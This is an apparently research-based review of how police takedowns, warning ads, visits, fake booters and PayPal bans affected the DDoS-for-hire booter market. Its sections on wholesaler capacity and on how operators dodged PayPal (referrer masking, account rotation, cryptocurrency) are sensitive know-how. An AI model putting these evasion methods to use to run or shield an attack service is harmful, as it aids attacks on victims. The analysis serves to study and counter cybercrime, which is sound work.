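Small booters buy attack capacity from wholesalers through an API, an interface that lets one computer send instructions to another. When a customer orders an attack, the small booter's website sends the wholesaler the victim's address and a key that identifies the paying account. The wholesaler's servers carry out the attack. One operator said that 70% of his or her capacity came from other sites, partly so that the operator could redirect police to the supplier. Another, who sold capacity, "couldn't count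 on both my hands and my toes" how many booters would fail without it.

If police seize the wholesaler, the small booter's website still loads and may still take money, but no attack follows. The owner has to find another supplier before customers decide that the site is a scam. Booter closures jumped after the Webstresser takedown, which Collier and colleagues attribute to the loss of Webstresser's capacity. Closing one large supplier can therefore remove booters that police never targeted. But the booters that disappeared had carried out few of the attacks, and within a few weeks the market looked much as it had before.

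Losing one skilled person can have the same effect. Few people in the trade are able and willing to manage attack servers. Several server managers quit after the December 2018 seizures, and booters that relied on them, directly or as resellers, could no longer deliver attacks. One operator wrote in a chat channel that a once-good booter "seemed to crumble" after its server manager left.

Logs from December 2022 show that most buyers of capacity reacted quickly. Nearly all automated orders to the seized booters went to ten vendors. These orders fell from around 1,400 sessions a day to fewer than 300 within a week, and the number of users sending them fell by more than 90%. Vu and colleagues could not see which suppliers these users turned to next.

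At least one buyer did not notice that police had closed a vendor. Starting in March 2023, three months after the closure, someone using a single key sent the vendor hundreds of order sessions a day for about six weeks. Most requested three-hour attacks on the same few victims. Vu and colleagues think the sender was probably a reseller, since an individual would have checked whether the attacks worked. Light Blue Touchpaper states as fact that some resellers missed the takedown for months.

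### Who gained from the closures

After the December 2018 seizures closed two of the three largest booters, the third grew until it carried out about 60% of the attacks that booters reported. Some smaller booters gained customers too, but Collier and colleagues found that a sudden influx could make a small site stop working. A few new booters opened right after the seizures but closed within weeks.

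Collier and colleagues argue that this concentration made the market more brittle, because closing the surviving booter would affect most customers. That holds only if police can shut it down, and the booter was hosted outside the United States and still operating when the study came out in 2021.

After police seized 48 booters in December 2022, the market recovered through smaller booters, none of which gained a large share. The year's two largest booters both survived the seizures, but each kept growing at about its earlier rate and did not absorb the seized booters' business. One major booter took over some business after the May 2023 wave, but far less than the survivor did in 2018. The market was already concentrated and did not become much more so.

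Vu and colleagues do not explain why the two outcomes differed. One likely reason is that in 2018 two market leaders disappeared at once, leaving many customers for the third to pick up. In 2022 the customers of the two leaders had no reason to move.

Attack counters may also understate how concentrated supply is. The website of a new booter that buys its capacity from one of the two leaders makes it look like an independent competitor. If many new booters did this in early 2023, attacks came to depend on fewer servers even as the number of booters grew. The logs are not enough to tell whether this happened, because they contain only orders sent to seized booters.

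### Why attacks recovered when traffic did not

Attacks recovered in six weeks even though sites could lose four-fifths of their visitors, partly because the seized booters had a smaller share of attacks than their number suggests. When police closed about half of the working booters in December 2022, the weekly attack total on booters' own counters fell by less than a fifth, from about 55 million to 45 million. Some of the closed booters had already reopened by the next count, which made the drop smaller. Part of the fall may also have been the usual Christmas lull, which would have ended in January whether or not anyone found a new booter.

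The remaining attacks may have come from sellers who changed their methods. Collier and colleagues believe sellers did this in 2019, moving from reflection to botnets. The botnets often carried out "Layer 7" attacks, in which hijacked computers open normal connections to a website and send it more requests than it can answer.

However, a change of attack method cannot explain the recovery in early 2023. The honeypot counts, which include only reflection attacks, also rebounded, and they would have stayed low if many customers had switched to botnets.

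Botnets have been important in the trade since then. *From Mirai to Gorilla*, by Weyns, Ferrero and colleagues, describes a for-hire botnet that operated from autumn 2024 to summer 2025, unusually long for a descendant of Mirai. In August 2025, Krebs on Security reported the arrest of a 22-year-old in Oregon on suspicion of running another, called Rapper Bot. Neither case shows that takedowns drove sellers to botnets. Operators had been turning Mirai's descendants into commercial services for years, and botnets have advantages against targets that can filter out reflected traffic.

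The visitors who disappeared may also have been people who rarely bought attacks, while a committed core kept ordering. Some people may visit a booter's website only out of curiosity, and a single subscriber can order many attacks. The three booters whose records Karami and colleagues obtained averaged more than 85 attacks per subscriber. Some booters also accept orders as commands in a chat channel, which add to the attack count without adding a visit to the website.

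Vu and colleagues see evidence of a committed core of users in the traffic after the May 2023 seizures. Visits to the domains that had replaced those seized in December fell by 70% but recovered within two weeks, which suggests that the remaining visitors were persistent. But most of the domains that police seized in May were these replacements, so some of the recovered traffic was people reaching a police notice. They may have been persistent, but they were not buying anything there.

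What operators say about their customers also counts against this explanation. They say most sales go to people who buy a few attacks and leave. If so, a booter that loses most of its visitors should soon lose most of its sales. Comparing each reopened booter's visits with its own attack counter would be a better test. If attacks per visit rose sharply after the seizures, heavy users had stayed and casual ones had left.

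New booters are the best-supported explanation, since the counters show that small sites made up for the lost attacks. New booters may also explain most of the puzzle. The published traffic figures cover the seized domains, their replacements and some fake booters that police ran, but not booters that police left alone or that opened later. A customer who moved from a seized booter to a new one would disappear from the traffic figures, but their attacks would still count towards the recovery.

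The counters cannot show who was buying. The new booters may have served customers displaced from the old ones, or newcomers who searched for a booter in January 2023 and had never heard of the sites that police closed in December. Because casual customers come and go so quickly, a market like this could recover even if most of the customers affected by a takedown never bought another attack.

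## Did warning people who look for booters work?

Search ads may have stopped the growth of attacks on the UK for about half a year. Police later ran seven similar campaigns in six other European countries, but only one coincided with a significant fall in attacks. One coincided with a significant rise, and five with no clear change. Police have also tried letters, home visits and fake booters, but the studies of booters do not isolate the effect of any of these on attacks.

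Most booter customers buy a few attacks and stop, so the market depends on new customers. Takedowns don't address this flow of newcomers. Police try to reduce it by warning people before they buy.

### The British search ads

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid Google to show ads to people in the UK who searched for booters. According to the 2021 article by Collier and colleagues, the agency aimed the ads at 16- to 24-year-olds, designed them with the help of psychologists and displayed its own name prominently on them. One ad read "DDoS is illegal". The ads linked to sponsored articles on gaming websites.

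An NCA officer told the researchers that people did not have to click on the ads for them to work. A teenager who searches Google for "booter" has just decided to buy an attack and isn't thinking about the police. He sees from the NCA ad at the top of the page that the police are interested in what he is doing.

The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, by far the cheapest measure that Collier and colleagues studied. It was also small, with ads that appeared about 12,700 times and drew 517 clicks in January 2018, according to figures cited by Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*. The NCA later adjusted its search terms, and in 2020 its ads appeared 5.32 million times and drew more than 57,000 clicks in just over two weeks.

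Collier and colleagues call this approach "influence policing". Police use advertising companies' targeting tools to send tailored messages to people who seem likely to offend. The NCA borrowed the idea from Prevent, the British programme for steering people away from terrorism. Collier and colleagues advise caution, because the potential harms are largely unknown and it is unclear who is responsible when a campaign goes wrong.

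Collier and colleagues judged the effect by comparing attacks on the UK with attacks on the United States, where the ads did not appear. They fitted a straight line to each country's attack counts before and during the campaign. The slopes below are apparently in points per week, on an index where each country's June 2016 level is 100.

| Period | UK slope | US slope |
|---|---|---|
| January to December 2017 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
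| During the ads | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Change | −3.3 | +1.5 |

Attacks on the UK stopped growing, while attacks on the United States grew faster than before. Attacks on France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia and Poland also kept rising, at least until the Webstresser takedown in April 2018. The UK count stayed flat until August, about two months after the ads ended, then jumped and began to grow again.

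### Why the ads might have kept newcomers out

Collier and colleagues think the ads worked by correcting a false belief. Booter users tell each other that booting does little harm and is more or less legal. Someone who has only just heard of booters has no strong reason to doubt this, and no friends among booter users to lose by walking away. An ad that contradicts these claims at the right moment may be enough to put that person off.

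This would explain why attacks levelled off but did not fall. Established customers don't need to search for a booter, so they would rarely see the ads. It would also explain why growth resumed, since people who first searched for a booter in the autumn of 2018 had never seen an NCA ad.

If most customers leave within weeks, ads that kept out every newcomer would soon have cut attacks steeply. The number of attacks instead stayed flat, which suggests that the ads kept out only enough people to cancel the market's growth.

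The low number of clicks is no reason to dismiss the result, because deterring even a few customers could prevent many attacks. Subscribers in Karami and colleagues' data averaged 85 attacks each, so deterring a hundred of them would prevent about 8,500 attacks, although a few heavy users probably raise that average a lot.

It is harder to tell whether the ads changed beliefs about the law or frightened people. Collier and colleagues favour the first explanation and say they did not observe deterrence in the classical sense. But the NCA officer's reasoning was about showing a police presence, and a former booter provider, who had quit after an email from American police several years earlier, said that learning someone is watching "scares you", especially "a younger kid". Attack counts cannot settle this, since either effect would mean fewer new customers.

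### Other explanations for the flat trend

The evidence still comes from one country over six months. Nobody assigned the ads at random, so some other change in Britain at the time could have produced the same result. The 2021 article lists the campaign as having a significant effect in the UK, but its regression tables contain no term for the ads, so it is hard to tell how much of the change could be due to chance. The article also gives slightly different UK slopes, 2.9 before the ads and 0.1 during them, for a longer earlier period, but the difference hardly matters.

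Two other events could have affected the British trend. On 19 December 2017, just before the ads began, a British court gave a 19-year-old a suspended sentence for offences connected with the vDOS booter. Attacks on the UK were then about 20% below the expected level for three weeks. This early dip and recovery should have made the UK trend slope upwards, so the sentencing is a poor explanation for a flat trend. The Webstresser takedown came late enough to lower the slope, but it reduced attacks on the United States by more than attacks on the UK, and the US trend still steepened.

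A more serious alternative explanation is that home visits, alone or together with the ads, produced the effect. Moneva and Leukfeldt point out that the NCA was also visiting young people at home and running workshops for them while the ads were on. Comparisons with the United States cannot separate the effect of the visits from that of the ads, because American teenagers got neither.

Honeypots record the victim's country, not the customer's. Collier and colleagues assume that the two are usually the same, because online games tend to match players from the same country. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite an unpublished analysis of a leaked database from one booter, in which 731 of 1,521 attacks on the Netherlands, or 48%, had been ordered from there. If the British share was similar, stopping all growth in British orders would have roughly halved the growth in attacks on the UK. For attacks to stop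 growing altogether, British orders would have had to fall. So either the British share was higher, the ads reduced British orders, or something else helped.

The timing is the best evidence that the ads worked. Growth in attacks stopped when the ads started and resumed after they ended, and coincidence is less likely to explain both changes than one. Collier and colleagues overstate the effect when they describe a "clear and lasting reduction", since attacks levelled off rather than fell and the effect was over by August. Elsewhere in the paper they are more careful and say that unknown factors may have caused the changes they observed.

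### Seven campaigns in six countries

Moneva and Leukfeldt tested the idea again with attack data from the same Cambridge honeypots. The Dutch police ran two campaigns in the Netherlands in 2021, then coordinated a third in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden from 23 December 2021 to the end of March 2022. Moneva and Leukfeldt excluded the Dutch part of the third campaign because it followed the previous one so closely, and counted each of the other five countries as a separate campaign.

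In a difference-in-differences analysis, researchers measure how much attacks changed in a country with ads, then subtract the change over the same weeks in countries without them. The UK slope changed by −3.3 and the American slope by +1.5, so the difference is −3.3 − 1.5 = −4.8. Subtracting the American change removes anything that affected both countries equally, such as school holidays or a new attack method.

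Moneva and Leukfeldt applied this to the number of attacks per week, not to slopes:

log(attacks) = country effect + week effect + β × treated + error

The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as Germany always suffering more attacks than Denmark. The week effect accounts for changes common to all countries that week. "Treated" is 1 in a country while its ads were running and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra change that came with the ads, and exp(β) − 1 converts it to a percentage. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

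| Campaign | Change in attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, January to April 2021 | +6% | −24% to +46% |
| Netherlands, August to December 2021 | +30% | +4% to +61% |
| Denmark, winter 2021–22 | −27% | −52% to +12% |
| Finland, winter 2021–22 | +14% | −41% to +121% |
| Norway, winter 2021–22 | −7% | −53% to +81% |
| Portugal, winter 2021–22 | −36% | −55% to −10% |
| Sweden, winter 2021–22 | +3% | −31% to +55% |

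Only the Portuguese fall and the second Dutch rise are statistically significant, and neither would remain so after a standard correction for running seven tests. The second Dutch campaign is also compared with only four months of earlier data, which came immediately after the first campaign. In Portugal, a week-by-week version of the model gives mostly positive estimates. Moneva and Leukfeldt attribute this to the model's baseline, the week just before the ads, when attacks on Portugal were unusually low.

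The method also assumes that attacks in both groups of countries would have moved in parallel without the ads, which nobody can check directly. Moneva and Leukfeldt began with six comparison countries: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain. When some of these had not moved in parallel with a treated country before the ads, they dropped them until the earlier difference was no longer significant. As a result, nearly every treated country had its own comparison group of three or four countries. The procedure is reasonable, but it makes the trends look more parallel than they were, and estimates from so few countries are fragile.

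Moneva and Leukfeldt find the evidence inconclusive and say that police should not justify warning ads solely by their effect on crime. They suggest that the British result may not have been entirely robust, since it did not recur in later data from the same source.

That last inference is weaker than it looks, because the study would probably have missed an effect as large as the British one. In 2017 attacks worldwide were growing by about 1% a week. If ads had stopped this growth, attacks would have been 1% below the expected level after one week and 13% below after 14 weeks, or about 7% below on average over a 14-week campaign. All five inconclusive results are compatible with a 7% fall. Reflection attacks were also declining through 2021, so the ads may have had little growth to stop.

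The campaigns also differed. The NCA's ads all stressed the law, while the later ones mixed legal warnings with other messages. The ads from the winter of 2021–22 also covered hacking and software for controlling other people's computers, so only some were about DDoS attacks. In Norway, Google suspended the police's account in early March for allegedly breaking its rules against evading its systems.

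### Does the wording matter?

The first Dutch campaign also tested different wordings. Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon (2022), in *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime*, compared four ads shown in rotation to people who searched for any of 123 terms, such as "free stresser" and "how to DDoS". Over 14 weeks the ads appeared 71,475 times and drew 4,457 clicks. The click rates below cover only ads at the top of the search results, because people click less on lower results.

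| Type of message | Headline, in English | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Social | DDoS ruins it for everyone | 9.3% |
| Deterrent | A DDoS attack is illegal | 7.6% |
| Informative | Do you want to DDoS a game? | 7.0% |
| Reorienting | Play fair; losers do DDoS | 5.4% |

The social ad asked whether the reader wanted to stop his friends from playing for the sake of a prank. It drew significantly more clicks than the legal warning, and the reorienting ad drew significantly fewer. However, Google did not assign the ads at random. It showed the social ad more than twice as often as the reorienting ad and does not disclose why.

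Clicks are a poor measure of whether a warning worked. Someone can take in the whole message of "A DDoS attack is illegal" without clicking, while a person who clicks on "Do you want to DDoS a game?" may be hoping to buy an attack. People who clicked also usually read little. The ads led to one of two websites, one with police branding and the other with an e-sports company's branding. About 85% of visitors to each site left immediately, and the rest stayed for an average of 17 or 18 seconds.

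Some of the people who saw the ads were probably not would-be attackers. Searches surged on 22 March 2021, the day of a large DDoS attack in the Netherlands, and the people searching may have included victims and people following the news.

Other experiments measured what people did after a warning. In several that Moneva and colleagues review, researchers left decoy computers open to hackers and showed some intruders a banner about surveillance or the law. The banners did not make a first intrusion less likely and had almost no effect on whether intruders came back. Intrusions became shorter in two experiments, but a later one contradicted this finding. Many of the intruders may have been automated programs, which a banner cannot deter.

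A test on people had a clearer result. Researchers advertised a fake pornography site that claimed to show performers who were barely adults, and some of the warnings they tried halved visits. Like first-time booter customers, the visitors were curious, one click away from something dubious, and able to leave without losing anything.

### Visits, letters and fake booters

Police have warned individual customers since at least 2015. That August, British officers arrested six people who had bought attacks from Lizard Stresser and visited about 50 others who had only registered on the site. Registering was not an offence, but the officers told them that DDoS attacks were illegal and could do serious damage. In December 2016, British police issued 30 "cease and desist" notices to users of another booter, Netspoof, and arrested 12.

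Seized customer records let police warn users on a larger scale. The Webstresser takedown gave them a list of 151,000 registered users, Verdict reported. Europol announced that 250 of the users in the UK would receive a visit or a warning.

A visit ought to be more persuasive than an ad, because it shows customers that police know their names. But Collier and colleagues did not follow the people who received visits or letters, and their attack counts are little help in judging the effect. The 2015 visits came before the period they modelled, and the December 2016 operation overlapped with the slump after HackForums closed its booter section. Police could test whether visits work by visiting a randomly chosen half of the people on a seized list and comparing how many from each half turn up in the next seized database.

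The NCA also set up fake booters shortly before the seizures of December 2022. According to Vu and colleagues, a customer whose usual site had vanished would find what looked like a working one, open an account, and then see a warning from the police. The NCA made home visits to a few of those who registered. It revealed the scheme in March 2023.

The sites received an estimated 7,001 visits in two months. Their busiest day was 30 December 2022, when they received 1,234 visits, about a third as many as all the seized booters and their replacements combined. Traffic then dropped quickly, and about a week later they had almost no visitors.

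Many visitors kept looking for a booter even after seeing a police notice. After the NCA closed the fake sites and put up the same notice that appeared on the seized domains, the researchers logged visits to the fake sites. They counted about 7,300 moves from seized booters to the fake sites and 6,800 in the other direction. The same person may account for many of these moves, but people deterred by the notice would have had little reason to try another site.

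Police ran fake booters mainly to make customers distrust every booter, including the real ones. The blog Light Blue Touchpaper calls this distrust "a powerful deterrent", but neither the post nor the study behind it measured how many people it deterred. Vu and colleagues add that police-run services raise questions about entrapment.

NCA staff also replied on HackForums to people who asked for DDoS attacks and other criminal services. Dutch officers entered Telegram channels to tell booter users that police had seized customer databases and would follow up on them. Both forces bought search ads again. All this happened around the seizures of December 2022 and May 2023, so the warnings may have contributed to the fall in attacks that winter, along with the loss of the websites.

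More recently, police have tried to keep booters out of search results. In 2018 booters could still buy ads on Google. Between April and August 2024 the NCA sent Google at least 25 removal requests, and Vu and colleagues report that booters have now almost disappeared from search engines. That should keep out newcomers who have no other way to find a seller. But more of the remaining users may now find booters through Telegram, where search ads cannot reach them.

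### Beliefs changed, but attacks came back

Forum posts, rather than attack counts, provide the best evidence that warnings changed minds. Vu and colleagues analysed 1,704 posts on HackForums from October 2022 to September 2023. Five years earlier, users had mostly mocked the British police as unskilled and short of resources. In the newer posts, some users said they feared arrest, and hardly anyone still treated booting as legal. One user warned others that the NCA was running fake DDoS sites, but still expected criminals to keep making plenty of money.

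Attacks recovered about six weeks after the first wave of seizures, and one set of honeypots recorded more attacks than before. If a false belief about the law had been sustaining demand, attacks should have fallen as that belief faded.

The explanation may be that the people who changed their minds were not the ones buying attacks. HackForums had banned booter ads in 2016, and by 2022 its members were more interested in small-scale fraud and get-rich-quick schemes. They had also read years of news about arrests. A 15-year-old who searches for a booter after losing a game has read none of that news, and may believe what HackForums users believed in 2017. Few posts were about fear of arrest, too. The forum evidence shows that people close to the trade changed their minds, but it provides little information about future customers.

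### The action of April 2026

The largest round of warnings so far came in the week of 13 April 2026, as part of Operation PowerOFF, the international campaign against booters. The operation involved more than 75,000 emails and letters to users, four arrests, 53 domain takedowns and 25 search warrants, according to a Europol press release quoted by Security Affairs. Police forces from 21 countries took part, including Brazil, Japan and Thailand. They also obtained databases with more than three million user accounts, according to The Hacker News (2026).

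Police combined these direct warnings with most of the methods they had tried before. The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) also lists search ads, the removal of more than 100 web addresses from search results, and warnings attached to payments on a blockchain, the public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions. The blockchain warnings were the newest method. Booter customers now pay mostly in cryptocurrency, so these warnings might reach someone who found a seller through a chat channel and never saw an ad.

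The 75,000 warnings amount to one for every 40 accounts in the databases. The share of actual customers who were warned was probably higher, since one person can open several accounts and many who register never buy anything. Even so, most account holders probably heard nothing from the police.

Europol's figures cover police activity but don't measure its effect on attacks. The booter trade certainly survived, since NightmareStresser was still running when the US Justice Department seized it in September. Its 550,000 users do not prove the April warnings failed, because a booter's user count includes everyone who has ever registered.

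Researchers could still estimate the letters' effect by comparing countries. All six countries from Moneva and Leukfeldt's study took part in the April action, as did Belgium, Germany and Poland from their comparison group. France, Italy and Spain did not. Losing 53 domains would have affected customers in all these countries, but the letters went mainly to people in some of them. If the letters worked, attacks should have fallen more in Denmark or Portugal than in Spain.

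## What happened when payment companies cut booters off?

Losing PayPal cost booters much of their income, and some closed. PayPal began freezing booters' accounts in June 2014. Within weeks, most of the 23 booters researchers were following could no longer take PayPal payments. After another round of freezes in August 2015, monthly revenue at vDOS, the most profitable booter of its day, fell by about half. But vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its two alleged operators in September 2016. Booters have since moved largely to cryptocurrency, which no single company can cut off.

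### How the researchers found the accounts

In early 2014 most booters took card payments through PayPal. This broke PayPal's terms of service, but PayPal first had to know which accounts belonged to booters. Karami and colleagues worked with PayPal and the FBI to identify them from the outside:

1. They found 60 booters that accepted PayPal, using web searches and forum advertisements.
2. They wrote crawlers, programs that visit websites automatically, to go through each booter's checkout. The booter redirected the crawler to PayPal's website, where it logged in like any customer. The code of the payment page contained the seller's account identifier, so the crawler could record it and leave without paying.
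3. They repeated this from 22 April to 7 June 2014 to learn how long each account normally stayed in use.
4. They then reported the accounts and the booters' domains to PayPal, and kept reporting new accounts as operators switched to them.
5. PayPal investigated and limited the accounts, which trapped any money in them. It also looked for other booter domains itself and limited the accounts linked to those.

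The crawlers ran until 24 July, which gave the researchers 47 days of data before the first reports and 47 days after.

PayPal could cut the booters off because they had broken its rules. Nobody had to prove a crime, so the same method might work against services that break a supplier's rules but no law.

### What happened to the 23 booters

Karami and colleagues report results for 23 of the 60 booters:

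| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New PayPal accounts seen | 119 | 133 |
| Average time an account stayed in use | 7.84 days | 3.07 days |
| Share of time PayPal was unavailable | 20% | 63% |
| Booters able to take PayPal on a given day | 70–80% | 10–30% |

The share of booters able to take PayPal fell to about half within a day or two, then to a low of around 10%. Seven of the 23 booters shut down, and most of the others switched payment methods.

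KrebsOnSecurity (2015), the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs, reported that only about 10% of the booters were "still active" at the lowest point. Some of the rest may still have been selling attacks for Bitcoin, because Karami and colleagues called a booter active only if it could take PayPal.

The shorter account life is weaker evidence of harm to booters than the loss of access, because operators sometimes replaced an account before PayPal could limit it. A few busy operators also pull the average down, including one booter that used 22 new accounts in the 47 days after the reports began. Averaging by booter instead of by account still gives a fall from 10.4 days to 3.6, which is just as steep.

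Operators and customers publicly confirmed the disruption. One operator complained on a forum that PayPal had limited five of his accounts and asked what could be done. The operators of a closed booter blamed PayPal on its front page, saying they had been paying for servers out of their own pockets.

### What the 2014 study leaves uncertain

The fall in PayPal access was too sudden and too large to be a coincidence. It is harder to say how many of the seven closures PayPal caused, because small booters often close anyway and there was no comparison group of booters that kept their accounts.

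The researchers' choice of 23 booters could bias the results in either direction. They kept only booters that had been able to take PayPal at least half the time before the reports began. A group chosen for a good record will usually do somewhat worse later, even if nobody interferes. They also required each booter to have used PayPal at least once after the reports began. This excluded any booter that closed or abandoned PayPal immediately, so the study may have missed some of the worst-hit sites.

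The 23 booters were also not all independent businesses. Thirteen shared at least one PayPal account with another booter, perhaps because an outsider was collecting payments for several of them. Two had the same number of accounts and the same average account life before and after the intervention, so they may have had a single owner.

Karami and colleagues say the intervention was too short to show whether the method would keep working, but their other data suggest that it did not keep booters off PayPal for long. In the winter of 2014–15 they tested attacks from 15 booters, nine of them among the 23, and paid for the subscriptions mostly through PayPal. Either PayPal was no longer looking as hard for booters or the operators had become better at hiding.

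The study also did not measure attacks across the whole market. A booter that can't take payments should soon deliver fewer attacks, but its customers may buy attacks elsewhere.

### How vDOS lost half its revenue

The effect on income is clearer at vDOS, because a hacker obtained its database. In *Booted*, Brunt, Pandey and McCoy (2017) used the leaked records to study the booter before and after it lost PayPal. Over two years, vDOS earned more than $597,000 and launched 915,000 attacks. KrebsOnSecurity (2016), which first reported the leak, put customers' spending at more than $618,000. Both figures come to about $25,000 a month, roughly five times Hutchings and Clayton's estimate for a typical booter.

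Later accounts confuse the dates. The study of 23 booters covers the summer of 2014, and its results do not include vDOS, where the trouble began in mid-August 2015. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) treats the two episodes as one. Vu and colleagues cite the vDOS study and date PayPal's action to 2017, but that is the year the study was published, months after vDOS had closed.

The monthly figures come from the passages of the study that KrebsOnSecurity quotes. Revenue peaked at more than $42,000 in the month before the intervention and was just over $20,000 in the last full month on record, in mid-2016. The fall is:

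(42,000 − 20,000) / 42,000 ≈ 52%

Measuring from the best month on record makes the fall look a little larger. PayPal and Bitcoin together brought in an average of about $37,500 a month over the five months before August 2015, and the fall from that average is 47%.

Much of the drop in vDOS's revenue came after other payment processors had joined PayPal in refusing its business. In August 2015, PayPal payments were $12,458 (44%) below their earlier average, but Bitcoin payments rose by $6,360 (71%), making up about half of the loss. In September vDOS found other companies to process card payments, and these brought in $18,167, more than PayPal's August shortfall. Most of them soon dropped vDOS too, probably after learning what it sold. By June 2016 they brought in only $1,700 a month, and in July every payment was in Bitcoin.

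Something else, such as competition from other booters, may have contributed over those 11 months. But revenue had been rising until PayPal acted, so the timing points to the payment ban.

An anonymous commenter on KrebsOnSecurity's 2017 report raised a better objection, claiming that PayPal had been closing booter accounts for years and that less than half of the PayPal money ever reached the owners. If so, $20,000 in Bitcoin could be worth more to them than $42,000 paid mostly through PayPal. There is no evidence for the "less than half" figure, but the general point is sound, since payment records don't show how much money PayPal later froze. If vDOS had kept exactly half of its PayPal income, it would have had about $23,000 a month before the ban, and its real loss would have been small.

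### Did the customers switch to Bitcoin?

Collier and colleagues, citing the vDOS study, report that only 11% of customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy used the same database in *Undermining Cybercrime* and also found that customers of PayPal and similar companies were unlikely to switch.

Many of the other 89% would soon have left even without the ban, as most booter customers do. Estimating the ban's effect would therefore require comparing the 11% with the share of customers who renewed in normal times. The fall in revenue is better evidence because it also reflects the loss of newcomers who would have paid by PayPal but never signed up.

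Attacks by vDOS customers also fell, from a recorded peak of slightly under 100,000 a month to slightly under 60,000 in the last month with data, a drop of about 40%. The attack records are incomplete, and Brunt and colleagues think they probably miss the true peak. Since attacks fell about as much as revenue, the customers who left were not just curious visitors who rarely launched an attack.

KrebsOnSecurity writes that most PayPal customers "simply went away and never came back", but the database only shows that they did not come back to vDOS. They may have stopped buying attacks or gone to another booter.

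### Why vDOS could survive on half the money

Brunt and colleagues found that vDOS had such extremely low costs that nearly all its revenue was profit. Attack servers are a booter's main expense, and the higher of the two prices that Karami and colleagues paid was $60 a month per server. At that price, 50 servers would have cost vDOS $3,000 a month, leaving a monthly profit of $39,000 at the peak and $17,000 after revenue fell to $20,000. The owners would have lost more than half their profit but still had good reason to continue.

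A small booter can absorb less lost revenue. If it takes in $400 a month and spends $250, losing half its revenue turns a $150 profit into a $50 loss. Asylum Stresser, an established booter whose database leaked in 2013, took in less than $2,000 a month on average and got 99.4% of it through PayPal. A site like that could hardly have covered its costs with its other income.

Payment bans are therefore more likely to close small booters than large ones. This limits how many attacks the bans prevent, because a few large booters carry out most attacks. The seven closures in 2014 may have removed many websites from the market while preventing few attacks.

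### How many visitors become customers

A payment ban can also turn away people who have never bought an attack. Karami and colleagues compared registered users with paying subscribers at three booters. One, which they call VDO after the first three letters of its domain, was almost certainly vDOS.

| Booter | Period | Payment methods | Registered users | Paying subscribers | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
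| Asylum Stresser | October 2011 to March 2013 | PayPal, MoneyBookers | 26,075 | 3,963 | 15% |
| VDO | December 2014 to February 2015 | PayPal, Bitcoin | 11,975 | 2,779 | 23% |
| Lizard Stresser | First two weeks, from December 2014 | Bitcoin only | 12,935 | 176 | 1.4% |

Karami and colleagues round Lizard Stresser's share to 2%. Bitcoin explains only part of the large gap between Lizard Stresser and Asylum. Lizard Stresser's owners had just claimed to have knocked the PlayStation and Xbox networks offline at Christmas, and the publicity probably brought in people who only wanted to look around. Its records also cover two weeks, compared with 18 months for Asylum, so its users had little time to decide whether to pay.

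Lizard Stresser received 42 support tickets from people asking to pay by PayPal, about one for every four subscribers. Even if all 42 had come from different people who then subscribed, the share of users who paid would have risen only to 1.7%. Others presumably gave up without sending a ticket, but nobody knows how many.

These shares also cast doubt on later estimates of what booters earn. Smirnova and Holt (2024), in *Exploring and Estimating the Revenues of Cybercrime-As-Service Providers*, modelled the revenue of 42 booters operating in 2019 and early 2020. They multiplied the average number of clients by the average price of each subscription level, weighted by the share of clients assumed to choose that level. They concluded that the potential revenue was large enough to attract operators despite the risk of arrest.

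Some of those clients might have registered without paying, so Smirnova and Holt halved the number and called the result conservative. But at most 23% of registered users paid at any of the three booters in the table. Using 23% instead of 50% would cut the estimates by more than half, and using Asylum's 15% would cut them by 70%. By 2019 many booters took cryptocurrency, which may have reduced the paying share further.

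### How operators got around the ban

The simplest response was to switch PayPal accounts faster than PayPal could limit them. Two of the 23 booters avoided long interruptions this way, using 22 and 17 new accounts in under seven weeks. But the crawlers found these accounts too, and the operator could lose the balance of each one that PayPal limited.

Other operators hid where their customers came from. When someone clicks a link, the browser normally sends the new website the address of the previous one. PayPal could use this "referrer" to connect an account with a booter. These operators sent customers through another website, so that PayPal saw only that site's address. Some changed this site whenever they changed accounts. PayPal could then no longer find the accounts from its own records alone, and someone had to go through the booter's checkout to find them.

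A few booters removed the automatic checkout and asked customers to open a support ticket to pay by PayPal. A crawler can't easily handle a support conversation, so investigators had to contact each of these booters themselves. But the operators also had to activate each subscription by hand, which put off customers who wanted to attack immediately.

Most booters started accepting Bitcoin and linked to services that sold it for card or PayPal payments. Some tried Google Wallet, but Google stopped processing payments for digital goods in March 2015. Others accepted WebMoney and Perfect Money, two online currencies that were not available to customers from the United States. That excluded a large part of the market, since more than 44% of the customer and seller accounts that PayPal connected with booters may have belonged to Americans.

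Later booters accepted even more forms of payment. Radware's *Putinstresser.eu, a Simple and Powerful Booter and Stresser Service* describes one that still took PayPal, along with Bitcoin, prepaid vouchers, the online wallet Skrill and "skins", decorative items from the shooting game Counter-Strike. Skins suited the trade well because a teenage gamer without a bank card might own some.

Karami and colleagues point out that many operators kept opening PayPal accounts even after losing money in earlier ones. The operators would have had little reason to do so if Bitcoin had brought in as many customers. In 2014, they apparently preferred to risk losing some of their money rather than lose customers.

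### Would a payment ban still work?

The direct evidence is about ten years old, and no later study has tracked a booter's income before and after it lost a payment method. Fewer booters now have PayPal accounts to close. In conference slides on booters, Vu (2025) describes a typical customer as someone with $10 to $20 who often pays in cryptocurrency.

The trade has also grown since it lost easy access to PayPal. Booters' own counters recorded about 55 million attacks a week in late 2022, while vDOS, the leading booter of 2015, never recorded as many as 100,000 in a month. The 2022 figure covers the whole market rather than one booter, and the counters may exaggerate, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Cryptocurrency can clearly support a large booter market.

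Payment bans may still have helped, since the market might have grown faster if booters had kept PayPal. Vu and colleagues still consider limiting convenient payment methods a possible way to disrupt booters. But the 11% of vDOS customers who switched did so in 2015 and 2016, when most people were unfamiliar with paying in Bitcoin. Today a beginner can buy cryptocurrency with a card and a phone app, so the share willing to switch is probably higher.

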